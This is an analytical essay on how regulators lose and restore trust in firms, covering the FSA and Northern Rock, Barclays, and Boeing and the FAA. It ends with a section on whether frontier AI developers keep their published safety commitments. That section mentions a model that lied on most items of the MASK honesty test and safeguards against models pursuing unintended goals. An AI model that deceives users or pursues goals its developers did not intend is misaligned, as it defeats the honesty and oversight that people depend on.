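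Suppose a supervisor is 90 per cent sure that a bank is careful. Careful banks have a serious lapse in 5 per cent of years, and careless ones in 40 per cent. The chance that the bank is careful and has a lapse this year is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance that it is careless and has one is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. If a lapse occurs, the supervisor's confidence should therefore fall to

0.045/(0.045 + 0.04), or about 53 per cent.

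Good conduct restores this confidence slowly, because even a careless bank has no lapse in 60 per cent of years. The supervisor began with odds of 9 to 1 in the bank's favour. The lapse divides those odds by 0.40/0.05 = 8, and each clean year multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58.

| Clean years since the lapse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the bank is careful | 53% | 64% | 74% | 82% | 88% | 92% |

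Confidence in the bank returns to its starting level after five years without a lapse. If a second lapse comes straight after the first, confidence drops to 12 per cent.

With the stakes used earlier, a supervisor needed to be 90 per cent sure of a firm before trusting it, or 66 per cent sure if checks caught most failures. After its lapse, this bank is below both thresholds. The supervisor could trust it again after five clean years without the checks, or after two with them.

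These numbers suit failures that happen fairly often. Suppose instead that careful firms have a disaster in 0.25 per cent of years and careless firms in 2 per cent. A disaster is still eight times as likely at a careless firm, so the supervisor's confidence again falls from 90 to 53 per cent after one. But even careless firms avoid disaster in 98 per cent of years, so it would take 118 clean years to restore that confidence. A firm can't realistically earn back trust by avoiding such rare events, so the supervisor needs other evidence that it has changed.

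The calculation assumes that the bank stays the same. If it replaces its managers, both the lapse and the good years before it become weaker evidence of how it will behave. Firms can apply the same reasoning to regulators. A bank that sees one clearly unfair penalty may need to see several years of reasonable decisions before it trusts the regulator again.

### Mistakes and lies

A supervisor will also want to know whether the bank failed because it lacked skill or because it was dishonest, since ability and integrity are separate grounds for trust. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains that people tend to judge the two differently. Most people accept that a capable person sometimes performs badly, so they don't treat one poor result as proof of incompetence. But they expect an honest person never to cheat, and they know that a dishonest person will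 often behave well when watched, so they give one dishonest act more weight than many honest ones.

A single lie can destroy trust that takes many years to rebuild. Suppose honest banks deliberately mislead their supervisor in 0.5 per cent of years and dishonest banks do so in 20 per cent. If a supervisor who is 90 per cent confident that a bank is honest discovers a lie, that confidence should fall to 18 per cent, and it would take 17 years without another lie to return to 90 per cent. Recovery would take longer in practice, because the supervisor relies partly on the bank's own reports to tell whether it has lied, and the lie makes both old and new reports less credible.

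Kim and colleagues also tested how an accused person can repair trust. They showed 200 business students a filmed interview with an applicant for an accounting job. The recruiter mentioned an allegation that the applicant had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return, either deliberately or because she did not know the tax code. The applicant either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the allegation and blamed office politics. Apologising generally worked better when the alleged fault was ignorance, and denial worked better when it was dishonesty. The difference appeared in three of the five measures, including willingness to hire her.

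In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from a licensing board that found her guilty or innocent. The pattern mostly held, but when the board found that she had misfiled on purpose, students who had heard her deny it trusted her almost as much, on most measures, as students who had heard her confess. A firm that expects its supervisor to react the same way has little reason to confess.

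Unlike the students, who judged a stranger from one short film, a supervisor can demand documents and will deal with the firm for years. Denial is also risky for a firm under investigation, because people may see it as a further violation, as DCU Business School's *Five Key Steps for Restoring Trust in the Public Sector* points out. Silence does not seem to help either. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) found in two experiments that it was a poor response to both kinds of lapse, since it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

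The evidence is less clear for organisations than for individuals. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that apologising for an organisation's ethical failure had mixed effects on trust. An apology repaired trust better than an excuse or a refusal to the extent that people found it more credible, but it also had another effect in the opposite direction.

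The tax experiments used the same false return and varied only whether the applicant had been ignorant or dishonest. A firm caught in a lie therefore has good reason to call it a mistake, and a supervisor has to find out who knew what, and when, to tell which it was.

### The cost to honest rivals

One firm's lapse is also evidence about its industry. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that 95 per cent of an industry's firms are careful, and a 20 per cent chance that only 70 per cent are. The supervisor is then 90 per cent confident that any one firm is careful. If one firm has a lapse, the chance that the industry is the worse kind rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and confidence in every other firm falls to about 86 per cent. A lapse at a second firm lowers confidence in the rest to about 81 per cent.

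When one firm lapses, a supervisor can fairly trust its competitors less, because competitors hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods. A firm that takes a reckless risk therefore bears only part of the damage, which gives its honest rivals a reason to want strict enforcement. American nuclear operators went further after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and founded an institute to inspect one another's plants.

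### Northern Rock and the FSA

Before the financial crisis, the FSA relied heavily on banks' boards and senior managers. Its governing statute required it to have regard to managers' responsibility for their own firms. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, describes how the FSA increasingly cited this requirement to defend not intervening in firms' business decisions. Supervisors checked that a bank had suitable systems and reporting lines. Before approving a senior manager, officials focused on criminal convictions, even for driving offences, much more than on whether the person could do the job.

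Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers. In early 2006 an FSA panel decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between its major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). Moore's *The blame game* (2008) reports that the FSA was supposed to monitor the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, but supervisors held only eight meetings for this purpose between January 2005 and August 2007. Black adds that the rest of the FSA assumed supervisors were doing far more monitoring.

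In June 2007 the FSA also allowed Northern Rock to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed, and the following month the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend. The markets that funded it froze in August. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and queues formed outside its branches the next day. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, published in January 2008, describes this as the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. The government guaranteed the bank's deposits within days and nationalised it in February 2008.

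The Treasury Committee called the directors the "principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and described their business model as reckless. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to ensure that the bank would not endanger the financial system. These look like lapses of competence on both sides, but evidence of dishonesty emerged later. In 2010 the FSA fined and banned the bank's former deputy chief executive, David Baker, over arrears figures that he knew left out about 1,900 loans.

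Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision* lists the failings that the FSA's internal auditors reported in March 2008, which included too few staff and a failure to press the bank's managers about the weakness of their business model. The FSA's board nevertheless reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation and said that better supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. That may be true, but the FSA had an interest in saying so, and nobody could test the claim.

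The lapse also led to closer supervision of other banks. The FSA's internal auditors concluded that Northern Rock's supervision was an extreme case and did not reflect normal practice with large firms. The FSA still set a minimum number of supervisors for every large firm and examined the funding and managers of all large firms more closely. It had good reason to do so, because the auditors' reassurance was the FSA's assessment of itself.

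After the wider crisis of 2008, the FSA changed its philosophy as well as its staffing. Its new chairman, Adair Turner, published a review of the crisis in March 2009. The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009) summarises the causes it identified as imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in the rules on banks' capital and liquidity, all underpinned by "an exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets". Turner also told MPs that politicians had pressed the FSA to be less intrusive, and that nobody was asking whether it was looking closely enough at banks' business models.

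Six days before the review appeared, Hector Sants had announced that the FSA would turn to intrusive supervision. Supervisors would now "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" and act if those judgments seemed dangerous. According to Katten, Sants promised 280 extra staff, a 30 per cent increase in supervisory capacity, and said people "should be very frightened of the FSA". He accepted that the new approach could stifle innovation, but thought society expected it of regulators. "Indeed, it was what they thought we were doing," he said, according to Investment Executive.

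The FSA applied this to individuals as well as firms. According to Black, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts between October 2008 and January 2010 and rejected 25. It also began to test whether firms' controls worked in practice. It had learned from Northern Rock that its own procedures could look excellent on paper while its staff did something else, and it concluded that the same could be true of banks.

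The new approach made it harder for firms to trust the FSA. Sants said executives should know "they will be judged on the consequences" of their decisions. He was contrasting this with box-ticking, but it was close to what firms had feared when they complained of hindsight. A supervisor can help firms avoid that problem by challenging risky plans in advance, but makes it worse by waiting for the result and then punishing the firm. Sants promised more challenge in advance, but also tougher punishment.

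### How far principles were to blame

Black thinks the crisis damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation more than it deserved. The FSA had supervised retail firms intensively under Treating Customers Fairly, which rested on a single Principle. It was also bringing more cases on the Principles alone, which rose from 30 per cent of its enforcement actions in 2006–07 to 44 per cent in 2007–08. It did not extend either practice to its supervision of large banks' financial soundness. Black concludes that the FSA's problem was arguably that it was "not principles based enough".

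She explains the difference mainly by politics. Retail customers vote, and selling to them is a business that can't easily move abroad, so the FSA could be strict about it. But London was competing with New York for wholesale banking, and politicians used "light touch" regulation to advertise the city. In any case, two of the weaknesses Turner identified, in capital and liquidity requirements, were not failures of broad principles.

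This is a good defence of principles in general, but it excuses too much in the FSA's version of them. Black's definition of the approach includes relying on firms' own controls, and the FSA relied on Northern Rock's managers without checking whether they deserved it. A fixed limit on short-term market funding would have restrained the bank even if its supervisors had never visited. Principles were a poor choice for a risk that could bring down a bank in a few days, especially when the regulator was not watching the bank, though they did not cause the run.

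The FSA replaced the name "principles-based" with "outcomes-focused" and kept its eleven Principles, but it stopped trusting senior managers. Black writes that "that trust has gone" and considers this a potentially fatal blow to principles-based regulation in practice. The trust did not return quickly: in 2012, near the end of his time at the FSA, Sants said that a regulator should work with firms in "constructive tension" and not in "partnership", according to City AM's *Sants*. Three years earlier, he still spoke of supervising "in partnership with responsible firms".

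### Barclays and conduct within the rules

A firm can also lose a supervisor's trust without clearly breaking a rule. In April 2012 Turner wrote to Marcus Agius, the chairman of Barclays, that over several years the bank had often seemed to seek an advantage through complex structures or aggressive interpretations of the rules. One of his examples was Protium, an offshore fund that bought about $12 billion of troubled assets from Barclays in 2009 with money the bank had lent it. Others concerned how Barclays valued assets and presented its capital position.

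Turner's complaint was about the cumulative impression, which can matter even when each incident is weak evidence. Suppose an opportunistic bank has a 20 per cent chance of taking an aggressive position on any given question, and a well-intentioned bank has a 10 per cent chance. Each aggressive position then halves the odds that the bank is well-intentioned. A supervisor who began 90 per cent sure of the bank's good intentions would be 82 per cent sure after one such position and 36 per cent sure after four.

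A fair supervisor also has to count the questions on which the bank was straightforward. With these numbers, about six ordinary answers cancel out an aggressive one. A list of its worst moments would make almost any bank look bad, so Turner's examples are persuasive only if they were a large share of the bank's important dealings with the FSA.

A supervisor who applies principles relies on the firm to ask what a duty is for. If a bank regularly asks how little the wording requires instead, its advice on what a principle means is less useful to the supervisor, even when it is correct. Barclays could reply that it was entitled to argue for any interpretation the rules allowed, but that answer is reasonable under detailed rules, not under principles. Turner's private warning seems a sensible response, since the bank learned from it, before any penalty, what was damaging the FSA's trust.

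In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million for misconduct over LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that some of its staff had tried to manipulate. Agius and the chief executive, Bob Diamond, resigned within a week. The FSA had been investigating LIBOR well before Turner wrote his letter, so the letter is not evidence that he had detected dishonesty from the bank's lawful conduct.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

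American aircraft certification is an example of a regulator withdrawing trust from a firm and later returning some of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check that parts of a new design meet the rules and issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had left much of the software's safety assessment to Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA therefore had reason to doubt the company's competence and its honesty.

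The FAA's reputation also suffered. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European officials later insisted on reviewing the repaired design themselves instead of relying on the FAA's assessment.

In November 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing certificates for every new 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after production defects that included small gaps where sections of the fuselage met. Boeing's employees kept many of their other delegated tasks.

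This remedy suited the 787 better than the 737 MAX. An inspector can find a badly joined fuselage by examining the aircraft. But MCAS was part of the approved design, so a dangerous aircraft could have passed inspection because it matched that design. Congress addressed design separately in December 2020, when it barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical design features until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. The law applied to all American manufacturers, including those that had not misled anyone.

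In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The FAA had taken back the final check and issued that aircraft's certificate itself, but it still missed the fault. The agency then limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and put more inspectors in the factories.

On 29 September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue some certificates for both models again, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA based the decision on a review of Boeing's production quality, and argued that the change would free its inspectors to watch aircraft being built. The missing bolts strongly support that argument, because an inspector was much more likely to notice they were missing during assembly than once the aircraft was finished. In October the FAA also raised the production limit to 42 a month.

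The evidence of improvement was harder for outsiders to assess. The FAA's announcement gave its conclusion about production quality without any figures. Less than three weeks earlier, the FAA had proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve an aircraft that the colleague thought did not comply. Boeing may well have improved in the following eighteen months. But the FAA relies on the independence of such colleagues when it delegates the issuing of certificates, and good production figures would not show whether they could now resist such pressure.

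Alternating weeks with Boeing lets the FAA compare the company's decisions with its own. Boeing knows whose week it is, but an aircraft takes much longer than a week to build, so the company can't easily save its best work for the FAA. It could still be more lenient in its own weeks. The FAA could test for this by re-examining a random sample of the aircraft Boeing has passed.

### What it takes to repair trust

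Repair usually begins with disclosure, and an apology alone is not enough. In the accounting experiments, the applicant's answer recovered only part of the trust the allegation had destroyed. A supervisor needs to know why a lapse happened to judge whether it will happen again. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi report that people find a response more sincere if it mentions changes in procedure. These changes are also more useful to a supervisor than regret, because the supervisor can check whether the firm has made them.

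Firms will disclose less if confessing harms them as much as being caught in a lie. Kim and colleagues suggest that managers may need to place more trust in people who admit a fault or less in people who falsely deny one. A regulator following this advice would give a clearly smaller penalty, though not immunity, to a firm that reports its own dishonesty, and a larger one to a firm that hides it.

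Outside checks can restore trust much faster than waiting for clean years. Suppose careful banks pass a demanding audit 95 per cent of the time and careless ones pass 30 per cent. Two passes would raise the supervisor's confidence in the bank from 53 per cent back to 92 per cent, as much as five years without a lapse would. The gain is much larger where disasters are rare, because clean years then provide almost no evidence. But the two audits have to be independent. The second pass adds very little if the second auditor relies on the first one's work or if the bank chooses what both of them see.

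A good audit result may not last if the firm still rewards the behaviour that caused the lapse. In 2010 the FSA announced a policy of fining firms up to 20 per cent of their revenue from the business involved, and individuals up to 40 per cent of their pay, and it wrote a code on how banks should pay their staff. The FSA also changed its own incentives. Black describes how its risk division, once marginal, gained the right to sign off supervisory plans. The division also assessed colleagues' contributions at supervisory meetings, which counted towards promotion, so a supervisor who had ignored a bank like Northern Rock would have had to explain this to people with a say in their career.

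Once there is evidence that the firm has changed, the regulator can restore its freedom in steps, starting with tasks where a failure would be limited and easy to see. The firm needs to know what it must do to reach the next step. Otherwise it has little reason to pay for improvements that the regulator may never recognise.

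## Whether frontier AI developers keep their safety commitments

Financial and aviation regulators could judge a firm by years of inspection records. Governments have few such records for frontier AI developers because the laws that apply to them are new. The best substitute is the safety promises that developers have published since 2023, which anyone can compare with what they did afterwards. SB 53 and similar laws now give some of these promises legal force.

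### Keeping, breaking, narrowing and rewriting a promise

Suppose a developer promises to test every major new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, and then does both. How much an observer learns from this depends on how much the developer gave up to keep its promise. For example, say a company that takes its promises seriously keeps 99 per cent of those that require a small sacrifice and 80 per cent of those that require a large one, while an opportunistic company keeps 95 and 20 per cent. An observer who initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either type should be 80 per cent confident that it takes its promises seriously after seeing it keep one promise that required a large sacrifice. It would take about 34 kept promises that required a small sacrifice to justify the same confidence.

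If a developer promises to test a model before release and then releases it untested, it has broken its promise. Observers then have to ask, as they would after a bank's lapse, whether the developer was careless or dishonest, and whether it admitted the failure before somebody else found it.

The developer might instead call the model an update to an old one and decide the promise doesn't cover it. This can be an honest reading, just as a bank can honestly misread a Principle. But banks had to interpret Principles that the FSA wrote, whereas a developer writes its own promise and could have made it clear. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and the same rule seems fair here. One narrow reading is weak evidence of bad faith, but a series would justify a warning like the one Adair Turner sent to Barclays.

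A developer can also delete the promise shortly before its first dangerous model is ready. It then never breaks the promise, and if it announces the change, its reports about its present models may be as honest as before. But outsiders learn that it may drop its promises when they become burdensome, which is when they would have been useful.

### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications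 for evidence. Two scorers working separately agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Wang and colleagues found an average score of 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures do not show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company that protects its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how. Other scores were too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations,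 even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The study therefore mainly measures what the public could see at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues partly blame the White House, which had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers also promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Researchers later scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Low scores are natural in such a young field, but the researchers also found that many commitments were too vague for outsiders to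 tell whether a company had kept them. Such commitments are nearly impossible to break, so a clean record is weak evidence that a company can be trusted.

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers graded companies' safety practices against an absolute standard, so a company could fail even if it had kept all its safety commitments.

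The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified dangers. The reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. A less worried panel might well have graded more generously. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add the safeguards they need. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone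 can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

### A missed deadline and three convenient readings

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the group's main findings from 2025 and early 2026 and some of the companies' replies. Gallagher criticizes the industry and argues for outside standards, but the companies often confirm the basic facts in their replies and dispute only what they had promised.

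xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the weakest defence. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version set a precise limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply.

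A numerical limit is supposed to prevent this kind of argument. If xAI wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one into the framework it had published only a week before. Gallagher also argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own. At best, xAI read its own framework very narrowly, but its conduct looks more like a breach.

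xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent and so came in just under the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by about 3 percentage points either way, so a 49 is hard to distinguish from a 51. The limit was also lenient to begin with, since a model that lies almost half the time on the test can pass. xAI kept its promise in this case, but an observer should not gain much confidence from that.

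OpenAI's dispute was about the meaning of a condition. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification meant OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

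OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the text and found no ambiguity.

Even if OpenAI's reading was honest, it means the safeguard applies only after a model shows long-range autonomy. The company also said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so the safeguard may never apply. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, since critics could not otherwise have argued about it. But the introduction alone gives a more reassuring picture than page 29 supports.

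Whether Google kept its commitment depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

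When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. This did not really answer the question, because Google's promise depended on performance, not on the underlying model. When asked again, Google said it had run additional safety evaluations before launch. If so, it may have kept its promise without showing publicly that it had.

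A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. The timing is consistent with that but does not prove it. If the suspicion is right, the spokesperson's first answer was false, which would damage trust more than a late evaluation. A regulator with access to Google's records could probably settle the question quickly, but nobody outside the company had that power. Nor could anyone rule on OpenAI's reading before GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale. British banks, by contrast, had a judge to decide what the FSA's Principles required of them.

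### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is different because the company openly withdrew its most important promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic intends to do whatever its rivals do from the much stronger safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

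The main reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer paused while its rivals continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. American politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards, because the research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Outsiders would have found loose definitions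 harder to notice, and the company deserves some credit for not using them.

The argument about rivals has some merit, but nearly every developer can make it. Each can believe that it is more careful than its competitors and that the world is safer if it stays ahead. Acting on that belief also earns the company more money. Gallagher recalls that in 2024 two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

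Version 3.0 partly addresses this. If Anthropic relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify a risky decision, it must explain the comparison in a published risk report and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Outsiders can therefore at least see the justification, although Anthropic still decides whether it is good enough.

Gallagher writes that version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause. The text supports this claim about the unconditional promise, but Anthropic kept two conditional promises that Gallagher does not mention. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

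| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
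| A close rival is careless, or nobody can tell | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, although the policy does not state it. It describes the situation that originally worried Anthropic, and probably the most likely one. Companies that make their caution depend on evidence about each other are like the regulator and firm that each wait for the other to trust first. Anthropic would need "strong evidence" about its rivals' safeguards, but rivals have little reason to publish it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but nobody could show that it had broken this statement, because it only describes an attitude.

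The policy's history includes smaller changes of the same sort. Anthropic (2026) lists cases from the policy's first year in which the company fell short of its own requirements. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It reported these failures voluntarily, which is a good sign of integrity, though it had little to lose by admitting them. It also responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard had to stop. It argued that the dangers did not depend much on theft by employees. That may be true, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first activated it.

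Other changes added oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The separate document for California

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. California can enforce that framework, but not version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and its pause commitment was still in force when the law took effect. If it had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, the law would have required it to publish a justification for dropping that commitment.

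Anthropic says that its voluntary policy covers only the risks it considers most serious, and that laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently. This is a fair reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should promise less in the enforceable one.

A law that requires developers to publish safety policies and follow them gives every developer an incentive to keep its legal promises modest and put its ambitious ones elsewhere. Ordinary legal caution probably explains why developers do this, for the reason Deutsche Bank's fine over its internal policy illustrated. The incentive exists even though SB 53's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. A state that wants stronger legal commitments has to set some minimum content itself.

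### How a binding pause affects testing

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and led its revision, thinks the promise to pause made the company's risk assessments less reliable. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down drastically while its competitors continued. Karnofsky felt that pressure, but he does not believe the company made unreasonable judgments.

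An example with invented numbers shows how this works even in an honest company. Suppose a developer loses 10 if it fails to declare that its model has crossed a threshold. If it loses 1 by declaring, because it only has to add some safeguards, it should declare once it thinks the chance of a crossing is above 10 per cent. If it loses 8 by declaring, because it has to pause, it will wait until the chance is above 80 per cent, so it will never declare if the available tests can't make it more than 60 per cent sure.

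Anthropic's experience with biological risk fits this fairly well. Anthropic reports that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It also reports that even a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. The company still applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, and it considered the burden reasonable. It might have acted more slowly if doing so had required a pause.

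A later event also seems to support Karnofsky. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A safety document dated the previous day had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The company was therefore willing to declare the threshold met early, on incomplete evidence, now that doing so no longer required a pause.

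Anthropic may, however, have made the declaration for legal reasons. It appeared in an amended prospectus, and investors can sue a company that leaves important risks out of a prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to recommend disclosure under either version of the policy. The timing also looks bad to a critic, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than nine months before announcing that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds on its list.

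Karnofsky identifies a real problem, but removing the pause is only one solution. The pressure arises because the company that would have to pause also interprets the tests. An independent evaluator could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the company could still be required to pause if it had. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews, so it treats them as an experiment. An evaluator also wouldn't stop rivals from continuing during the pause. A government would have to impose the same pause on all of them.

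### Whether an announced revision breaches trust

Whether Anthropic breached anyone's trust depends first on who relied on its promise to pause. Some employees probably did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Legislators may have relied on the promise too, since Anthropic says policies like its own helped shape SB 53.

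It is less clear whether they were right to rely on it. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and early versions of the idea included an escape clause for a race with reckless rivals. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for many people thinking it had bound itself. One critic says they heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. A promise that includes a clause allowing changes is still a promise, and people who hear it from staff will reasonably give that clause less weight.

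Anthropic's revision withdrew the pause, which was a lapse toward anyone who had reasonably relied on it. It was not a lie, since the company announced and explained the change. The sensible response is to lower one's confidence in Anthropic's promises about the future more than in its reports about the present. Regulators have done much the same thing to firms. The FSA, for example, withdrew its assurance about cases based on the Principles alone.

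GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. The conclusion seems right, but it leaves out a third option, which was to give notice of the change. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, a year before it happened, and outsiders went on relying on the old policy in the meantime. Anthropic then announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

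A company could promise to announce any weakening of its safety policy at least six months before the change takes effect. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to respond, and the company could not drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic's current rules require it only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. SB 53 is looser, giving companies 30 days after a change to publish it.

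### Pauses that nobody required

Karnofsky, defending the revision in February 2026, doubted that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but, as the Future of Life Institute noted, only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together. OpenAI has since paused twice on its own.

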